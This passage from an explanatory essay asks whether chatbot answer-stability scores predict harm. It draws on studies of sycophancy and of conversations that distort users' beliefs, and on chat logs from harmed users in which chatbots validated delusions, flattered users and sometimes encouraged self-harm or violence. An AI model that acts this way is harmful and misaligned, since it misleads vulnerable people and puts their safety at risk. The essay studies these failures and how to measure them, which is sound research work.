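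Most sycophantic conversations involved no pushback. The sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations with pushback and 9% in those without. If users pushed back in about 16% of all conversations, just over a quarter of the sycophantic ones included pushback (0.16 × 18% = 2.9% of all conversations, against 0.84 × 9% = 7.6% without). A test that measures only how a model reacts to objections would miss the sycophancy in the rest.

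Anthropic used the results to train later models, then stress-tested them. It took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, showed part of each to a new model as if that model had written the earlier replies, and graded the next response. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing conversations in which older models had failed may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

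The developer based this score on real users' conversations but didn't link it to what happened to those users. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked. It has shown that newer models give less sycophantic replies in difficult conversations, but not that people who use them make better decisions.

### Conversations that may distort a user's judgment

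*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of an effect on users themselves. One Claude model filtered out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, on a scale from none to severe. Confirming a delusion or providing fabricated information counted as severe potential to distort beliefs.

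The raters found this severe potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

The researchers also looked for evidence that the distortion had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to adopt a false belief and often to act on it, for example by confronting supposed conspirators or ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, they appeared to act against their own values. Some later said they regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

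Sharma, McCain and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound because few people return to report what happened. That is reasonable, but classification errors could also make the figures too high. Wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 2,000 would account for the whole 0.048%. In the validation, the rating model usually came within one severity level of a human's rating, so it could have rated some moderate cases as severe.

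The most common way of distorting beliefs in these conversations was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically sought confirmation, received it and built on it, and seldom tested what Claude told them. A model could behave like this throughout a conversation without changing an answer, so instability under pressure doesn't seem to be the main problem.

The study also offers a possible explanation for the favourable A/B test of the GPT-4o update. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted in ways they regretted. People can rate a conversation poorly if they notice that it harmed them, but someone who has accepted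 a false belief may think the chatbot was helpful.

### The chat logs of people who were harmed

Ordinary chat logs contain few very long conversations, which may pose different risks. The collections used by Biswas and Lin average 3.3 and 6.9 exchanges per conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, argues that general-use logs miss the long conversations and emotional dynamics of vulnerable users.

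*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, or whose families had. Some participants came through a support organisation, and journalists had corroborated several of the cases. One participant died by suicide. The researchers defined 28 message features and used a Gemini model to detect them. Its labels agreed moderately with the majority judgment of human annotators (kappa 0.57), nearly as well as the annotators agreed with one another (0.61).

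The logs contain serious failures. Participants expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The researchers also report that it encouraged violent thoughts, though the paper gives the rate as 17% in one place and a third in another. Replies that encourage self-harm or violence are harmful by any reasonable standard, whatever their effect on the person who read them.

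The paper's figures for sycophancy are harder to interpret. It puts the share of the chatbots' messages that showed sycophancy at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures include messages that merely summarised what the user had said, which can be a normal way to check understanding. Such summaries appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. A clearer sign of sycophancy is that 37.5% of the messages attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. None of the 28 features was a change of answer under pressure, so the logs don't show whether these chatbots had high flip rates.

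Moore and colleagues also had no comparison group. They sought out people who had suffered harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. If the same chatbots attributed grand significance to all users at the 37.5% rate found among these 19 people, that rate could not explain why these people came to harm and others didn't. The researchers acknowledge that their results are correlations. For example, conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, but such messages could be a cause or a result of a user's deep involvement.

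By the paper's count, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, though the model could not be identified for nine participants. Many ChatGPT users had GPT-4o at the time, so this share doesn't show that it was more dangerous than other models.

Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits that two legal organisations filed against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. These are one side's claims, and filing them doesn't establish that a chatbot caused the harm, though the lawsuits may bring evidence to light.

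### Why logs can mislead about cause

Even a large, representative set of logs can make agreement look harmful when it has no effect, because users who want agreement are more likely to get it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users start with a firm false belief and press the chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot agrees with 60% of these users and 10% of the other 900. Whatever the chatbot replies, 80% of the first group and 5% of the second will hold a false belief afterwards.

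| | Users | Hold a false belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot agreed | 150 | 52.5 (35%) |
| Chatbot didn't agree | 850 | 72.5 (9%) |

False beliefs are about four times as common among users the chatbot agreed with, although its replies changed nobody's mind. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that signs of actual distortion were more common among vulnerable or strongly attached users, but something similar could affect that finding. Those users may be easier to influence, or they may already have been more likely to hold distorted beliefs.

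In the rated conversations, the potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. The researchers couldn't separate the models' effect from changes in who gave feedback and how much people disclosed.

Logs can also hide harm, because most decisions happen after the conversation ends. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that a person may stop writing because they have what they wanted or because they have given up. The hiker's log would end with the chatbot's wrong answer about boiling water, whether she then packed one gas canister or looked the answer up. Some users also consult other people. In Anthropic's study, 22% mentioned seeking support elsewhere, and the true share may be higher because not everyone would mention it.

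Anthropic proposes interviewing people after Claude has given them guidance. Interviews could show what users did, but not what they would have done with a less agreeable model. Researchers need a comparison to learn that. A sudden change in a model, such as the GPT-4o update and its withdrawal, might provide one as a natural experiment.

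## What evidence would show that a stability score predicts harm?

Comparing the users of two models can show that one does more harm than the other. Showing that a stability score predicts such differences takes more evidence. Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate measures, such as blood pressure used in place of survival. Some of these measures have been reliable, but others have been badly misleading.

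### How a sensible surrogate failed

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats. In an extra beat, the left ventricle contracts before it has filled, so it pumps too little blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that the beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is often fatal. People with extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats with drugs seemed likely to save lives.

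The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats, the surrogate, would reduce deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers tried three drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to a drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already worked, by the surrogate measure, for everyone in the comparison. But over the next ten months or so, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%).

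The researchers stopped giving patients those two drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer use treatments designed solely to suppress these beats.

A flip rate could mislead developers in the same way. People may make worse decisions when a chatbot abandons a right answer, and training may make a model do this less often. Even if both are true, the training could leave users worse off.

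Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe several ways surrogates fail, all of which could apply to stability scores. A surrogate may accompany the outcome without causing it. For example, models that flip often may also give worse first answers, and those answers could cause the harm. Harm can also occur without any flips, as when a chatbot agrees with its user from the start. The treatment may also have side effects. For example, training a model not to flip could make it ignore evidence.

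### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. The left column below follows the version in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis. The right column applies each criterion to stability.

| Medical surrogate | Stability score |
|---|---|
| The treatment improves the patients' outcome | People who get a steadier model make better decisions |
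| The treatment improves the surrogate | The steadier model makes fewer corrupting flips |
| The surrogate and the outcome are correlated | People whose chatbot makes a corrupting flip make worse decisions |
| After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome | Among people whose chatbots flipped equally often, it makes no difference which model they used |

The drugs in CAST suppressed the extra beats but failed the test of improving the patients' outcome.

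The requirement that no effect remains after adjustment is the hardest to meet. All of the steadier model's benefit would have to come from making fewer bad flips. If that model were also better informed or more polite, the requirement could fail even if flips did serious harm. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* points out that a single trial rarely has enough participants to check it.

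A flip rate describes a model, so in a trial of two models everyone in the same group has the same score. Researchers can record whether a flip occurred in each person's conversation, but they need many models to separate the effect of the score from the effects of the other differences between the models.

### Why differences between users aren't enough

Medical researchers now often validate surrogates by combining many trials. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) say in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* that a surrogate should pass two tests. Patients with better surrogate values should have better outcomes, and treatments that improve the surrogate more should improve the outcome more. A surrogate can pass the first test and fail the second.

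The hypothetical figures below show how this could happen with two chatbots.

| | Unsteady model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see a flip | 30% | 10% |
| Right decisions among users who see a flip | 50% | 46% |
| Right decisions among the other users | 70% | 66% |
| Right decisions overall | 64% | 64% |

People make no better decisions with the steady model, even though fewer of them see a flip. With either model, people who see a flip do 20 percentage points worse than people who don't, and the share who see one is 20 points lower with the steady model. From those figures alone, we would expect the steady model to improve decisions by 4 points. The improvement may be missing because the steady model also keeps its wrong answers when users offer good evidence. Comparing people within one model can't show that the steady model fails to help, however many people take part.

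High blood pressure predicts harm, and lowering it with drugs reduces that harm. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure brought proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. But the benefits differed between types of drug, and Manyara and colleagues say more evidence is needed before assuming the same for renal denervation, a procedure on the nerves of the kidneys. Similarly, evidence that one kind of training reduces both a model's flips and harm to its users wouldn't establish that another kind does.

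Many other surrogates do worse. In a review of cancer trials that Manyara and colleagues cite, the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and treatment effects on survival was 0.7 or less for 52% of the surrogates. It reached 0.85 for only 23%.

Weir and Taylor describe a hierarchy of evidence with plausibility at the bottom, correlation between patients above it, and agreement between treatment effects at the top. Many warnings about unstable models rest on plausibility alone. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on decisions comes closest to the top, but it used only two models and measured how one-sided their arguments were rather than how often the models changed position.

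Even a useful surrogate can exaggerate a benefit. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 trials in which treatment effects were 28–48% larger on average when researchers measured surrogates than when they measured outcomes that mattered to patients. ChatBench found a similar exaggeration. A 25-point gap between two models shrank to 9 points or less among their users.

### What a benchmark score can support

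Psychologists treat these problems as questions of validity. A test has construct validity if its scores support claims about the concept it is meant to measure. A stability test should use questions and objections that represent those real users raise. Its scores should agree with those of other tests that measure whether models yield to pressure, and they shouldn't depend on irrelevant details such as where a formatting instruction appears. The inconsistent rankings and measurement confounds described earlier are reasons to doubt that current tests meet these requirements.

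Such weaknesses are common among benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025).

| What the review looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| A definition of the concept | 78.2% |
| A disputed or unclear definition, among benchmarks that gave one | 47.8% |
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
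| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers that only argued that their design captured what users want. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so the figures may not apply to those.

A stability score also needs predictive validity, meaning that it predicts outcomes outside the test. Alaa and colleagues tested this for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They matched each question with ten real patient records that called for the same drug or diagnosis, then tested seven models on both. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the real cases, where it often gave no answer. Llama 3 got 54% of the exam questions and 48% of the real cases right.

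Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two scores modest, but it is about −0.06 in the seven pairs of figures they published. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.78 to +0.72. Their experiment included too few models to show whether the benchmark is worthless or very good, and a test of stability scores on seven models would have the same problem.

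The amount of evidence a score needs also depends on what people want to conclude from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) follows an argument-based account, in which validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. Under this account, researchers state the conclusion, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. If a model changes 30% of its answers in a stability test, someone might draw the following conclusions.

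| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model would flip about 30% of the time on similar questions | Enough fairly sampled questions that the model didn't see in training |
| It would flip about as often in other stability tests | Similar results with other questions, objections and scoring rules |
| It tends to yield to pressure in general | Objections that represent the pressure people apply |
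| Its users make worse decisions than users of a steadier model | A comparison of users across many models |
| The developer shouldn't release it | A release rule that does more good than harm, is fair to different groups and has no bad side effects |

A forecast of harm depends on the row about users' decisions, which isn't one of Freiesleben and Zezulka's steps. Evidence for one row doesn't establish the next. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that even a valid interpretation of a score doesn't by itself justify using the score to make decisions.

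A stability score might also support a narrower conclusion, about which of two models will do more harm rather than how much harm either will do. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar case, in which researchers recreated ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures. Models were 11–14% less accurate on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same.

### An experiment on flips and an experiment on scores

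Two experiments could test the link between stability scores and harm, and neither could replace the other. In the first, researchers would control the chatbot's replies to find out what flips do to people. This wouldn't test the score, because the researchers would decide when the chatbot flips. In the second, people would talk freely with many different models to find out whether the models' scores predict how their users fare. If users of unstable models did worse, the cause might be something other than flips.

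In the experiment on flips, participants would answer two-option factual questions that few people are sure how to answer. They would see the chatbot's answer, and the researchers would randomly prompt half of them to challenge it. For everyone else, the chatbot would say that it had rechecked its answer. The chatbot would then keep or change its answer, also at random.

| | Chatbot keeps its answer | Chatbot changes its answer |
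|---|---|---|
| First answer was right | The user should follow it | The user should reject the new answer |
| First answer was wrong | The user should reject it | The user should follow the new answer |

With all four combinations, researchers could tell whether people distinguish corrupting flips (right to wrong) from corrective ones (wrong to right). By including a group that issued no challenge, they could also tell whether a changed answer affects users differently when the users provoked the change.

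Participants would earn money for each right answer and could spend some of it to look an answer up. The researchers would record each participant's choice and confidence after every message. They could then measure over-reliance, under-reliance and calibration separately for answers the chatbot kept and answers it changed.

The experiment on scores would go as follows.

1. Score at least 20 models on several stability tests, reporting corrupting and corrective flips separately. Also measure how accurate each model's first answers are, and make sure that the models don't change before the study ends.
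2. Publish the scores along with predictions of how the models' users will fare, and say in advance which results would count against the predictions.
3. Randomly assign people to one of the models or to no chatbot. The group without a chatbot shows whether even an unstable model is better than none.
4. Randomly prompt some people to challenge answers they doubt, and leave the rest to behave as they normally would. The unprompted group shows how often people challenge right and wrong answers.
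5. Record decisions and confidence after each answer, with money at stake.
6. Contact the participants a month later to see which false beliefs have lasted and how they use a chatbot on new questions.

Differences in ability could still explain a link between scores and outcomes in this experiment. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size predicts benchmark results so strongly that estimates of models' separate abilities can mostly reflect size. If larger models flip less and also give better first answers, their users may do better for reasons unrelated to flips. Researchers could reduce this problem by including models with similar accuracy but different flip rates, or several versions of one model trained to be more or less firm.

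### How many people and how many models

Suppose that 70% of decisions are right with a steady model and 65% with an unstable one. At the usual 5% significance threshold (two-sided), an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of right decisions, and 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and the 80% chance of detection. The formula assumes that each person makes one decision. If each person made ten decisions, and any two decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, about 260 people per group would be enough.

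But the effect in ordinary use may be much smaller than 5 points. In the earlier example of a model that is right 80% of the time, users challenged 10% of its answers, and the flips left about 11 more decisions in 1,000 wrong, a fall of 1.1 points. Detecting a fall from 70% to 68.9% would take about 27,500 people per group. If users challenged every answer, the fall would be ten times as large and about 300 people per group would be enough, which is why the experiments prompt people to challenge answers. Researchers could then use the challenge rate among unprompted users to estimate the effect in ordinary use.

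These figures are for comparing two models. To test whether the score predicts outcomes, researchers need many models, because each model contributes only one score and one average outcome. Under the same assumptions about significance and detection, the number of models needed to detect a correlation r is

n = 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

where artanh r = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]. For a correlation of 0.6, artanh r is 0.693 and n is 19.3, so the study needs about 20 models. A million people using two models couldn't replace them.

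The formula assumes that researchers know exactly how well each model's users do. With a limited number of people per model, chance differences between groups weaken the measured correlation. The table assumes that each person makes one decision and that the true share of right decisions averages about 70% across models, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

| People per model | Expected correlation, if the true one is 0.60 | Models needed | People in total |
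|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 25 | 25,000 |
| 200 | 0.41 | 45 | 9,000 |

Adding models can therefore be a better use of participants than adding people to each model, provided that enough suitable models exist.

Detecting a correlation also does not come close to showing that the score is a good substitute for the outcome. If researchers found a correlation of 0.6 across 20 models, the 95% interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.82. Weir and Taylor report that IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments, considers a surrogate's validity high only if the lower end of the correlation's 95% interval is at least 0.85. Even with an observed correlation of 0.90, meeting this standard would take about 85 models. The standard may be too strict for a test that only helps developers choose which models to examine more closely, but it is reasonable for a score that would replace studies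 of users.

### Limits on exposing people to bad advice

The experiment on flips gives some people wrong answers, so it must use questions for which a wrong answer is harmless. A volunteer can be briefly misled about the population of South America, for example, but not about a diagnosis, because a patient who sees a chatbot retract a correct diagnosis might skip treatment. Researchers should warn participants that the chatbot can be wrong, correct every false answer, and make sure nobody loses money because of the group they were assigned to.

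Correcting the answers conflicts with measuring how long false beliefs last. The researchers could delay corrections about trivial facts until the follow-up a month later, if participants agree in advance that some corrections may come late. For anything that might affect a real decision, they should correct errors immediately and use the follow-up only to measure how people treat a chatbot's answers to new questions.

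In medicine or finance, researchers could instead test a possible improvement by randomly giving people either the chatbot already in use or a version trained to make fewer corrupting flips. The researchers would not knowingly give anyone worse advice than they would otherwise get. But the treatment in CAST also looked like an improvement, so an independent group should monitor the results and stop the experiment if the new version does harm.

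Small experiments also can't measure rare, severe harm. Researchers at Anthropic found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in about one Claude conversation in 1,300. If 1,370 people each had one conversation, we would expect about one such case. An experiment would probably exclude people in a mental health crisis, who may be at the greatest risk.

### Using staged updates as natural experiments

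Developers often release a new version of a model to some users before others. If they choose the early group at random, the release can serve as an experiment with far more people than a laboratory study. Researchers would score both versions for stability, then measure how well the two groups of users do before and after the update.

Suppose that the share of right decisions falls from 70% to 66% among people who get the update, and from 70% to 69% among those still waiting for it. The estimated effect of the update is

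(66 − 70) − (69 − 70) = −3 percentage points

Subtracting the change among people still waiting for the update removes influences that affected everyone, such as harder questions that week. If the developer gives the update to paying customers first, the calculation is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

A single update shows only whether one new version is better or worse than the last. To test whether the score predicts harm, researchers would compare the change in flip rate with the change in users' outcomes across 20 or more updates, ideally from several developers. This is like comparing blood pressure drugs across trials. If a developer withdraws an update, researchers can also check whether outcomes return to their earlier level.

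The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows why this evidence might be difficult to collect. The update combined several changes, so any effect on users could have come from memory or flattery instead of the model changing its answers under pressure. OpenAI also began to withdraw it after four days, which left little time to observe users' decisions. But OpenAI had run an A/B test before the launch, and it could have asked the users in that test questions with known answers before and after they talked to the chatbot. That would have measured something closer to harm than their ratings and usage did.

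### Results that would count against the link

Some findings would suggest that stability scores don't predict harm, or that flips do little harm to begin with.

- The scores have almost no correlation with users' outcomes across many models. Twenty models wouldn't be enough to establish this, since the interval around a correlation of zero would run from −0.44 to +0.44. Ruling out a correlation above 0.3 would take about 44.
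- The correlation disappears among models whose first answers are equally accurate. The score would then be an indirect measure of ability, and developers could simply measure accuracy.
- People act on corrective flips but reject most corrupting ones, or look the answer up whenever the model changes it. A high flip rate might then be harmless or even useful.
- People given firmer versions of a model make no better decisions, or make worse ones. This would be the closest parallel to CAST, and it would count against training models for a better stability score even if unstable models generally had worse-off users.

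Corrupting flips could clearly harm people in the controlled experiment even if scores don't predict outcomes in free conversation. In that case, the tests may be using the wrong objections, or users may rarely challenge right answers. Flips would still be worth preventing, but developers would need a better way to measure them.

If stability scores predicted outcomes for factual questions but not for personal advice, that would count against using one score for both. Manyara and colleagues warn that a surrogate measure validated in one setting may not work in another.

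### Whether to act before the evidence arrives

These studies could take years, and developers replace their models much faster than that. People who want to act sooner can argue that a corrupting flip is an error whatever the user does next. A small risk per conversation can also add up to a lot of harm when hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot. Waiting for proof would leave users exposed to a problem that developers can already detect and may be able to reduce.

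Medicine has a precedent for acting early. Weir and Taylor explain that in 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began allowing accelerated approval of drugs for serious illnesses based on surrogates. But the use of surrogates spread far beyond the emergencies that had justified it. Of the FDA's cancer drug approvals that relied on surrogates between 1992 and 2019, 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality.

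The main argument for waiting is that developers may train their models to improve whatever score they have to report, and a stability score could reward stubbornness. In one case from Ma and colleagues, yielding to pressure fell by 33 points, but correction in response to evidence also fell, by about 50.

Whether that trade would hurt users depends on how accurate the model is and how often users challenge its right and wrong answers. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. Users press it without evidence on 10% of the right answers and bring evidence against 10% of the wrong ones. Training with those effects would save about 26 right answers and lose 10 corrections. If 400 were right, it would save about 13 right answers and lose 30 corrections. Even with the more accurate model, the losses would exceed the gains if the share of wrong answers that users challenged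 with evidence were more than about 2.6 times the share of right answers they pressed without it.

Stubbornness is therefore a strong reason not to reward a low flip rate alone, but it is not a decisive reason to wait. Developers could start publishing corrupting flips, corrective flips and responses to evidence now, since together they reveal stubbornness. A rule that blocks a model's release because of its score needs more evidence, because it could keep a better model from users or push developers towards the wrong kind of training. Weir and Taylor recommend more use of conditional approval, in which regulators provisionally accept a surrogate and reassess the treatment once trials have measured the outcomes that matter to patients. A release rule for chatbots could work the same way, expiring unless studies of users confirm that the score predicts harm.
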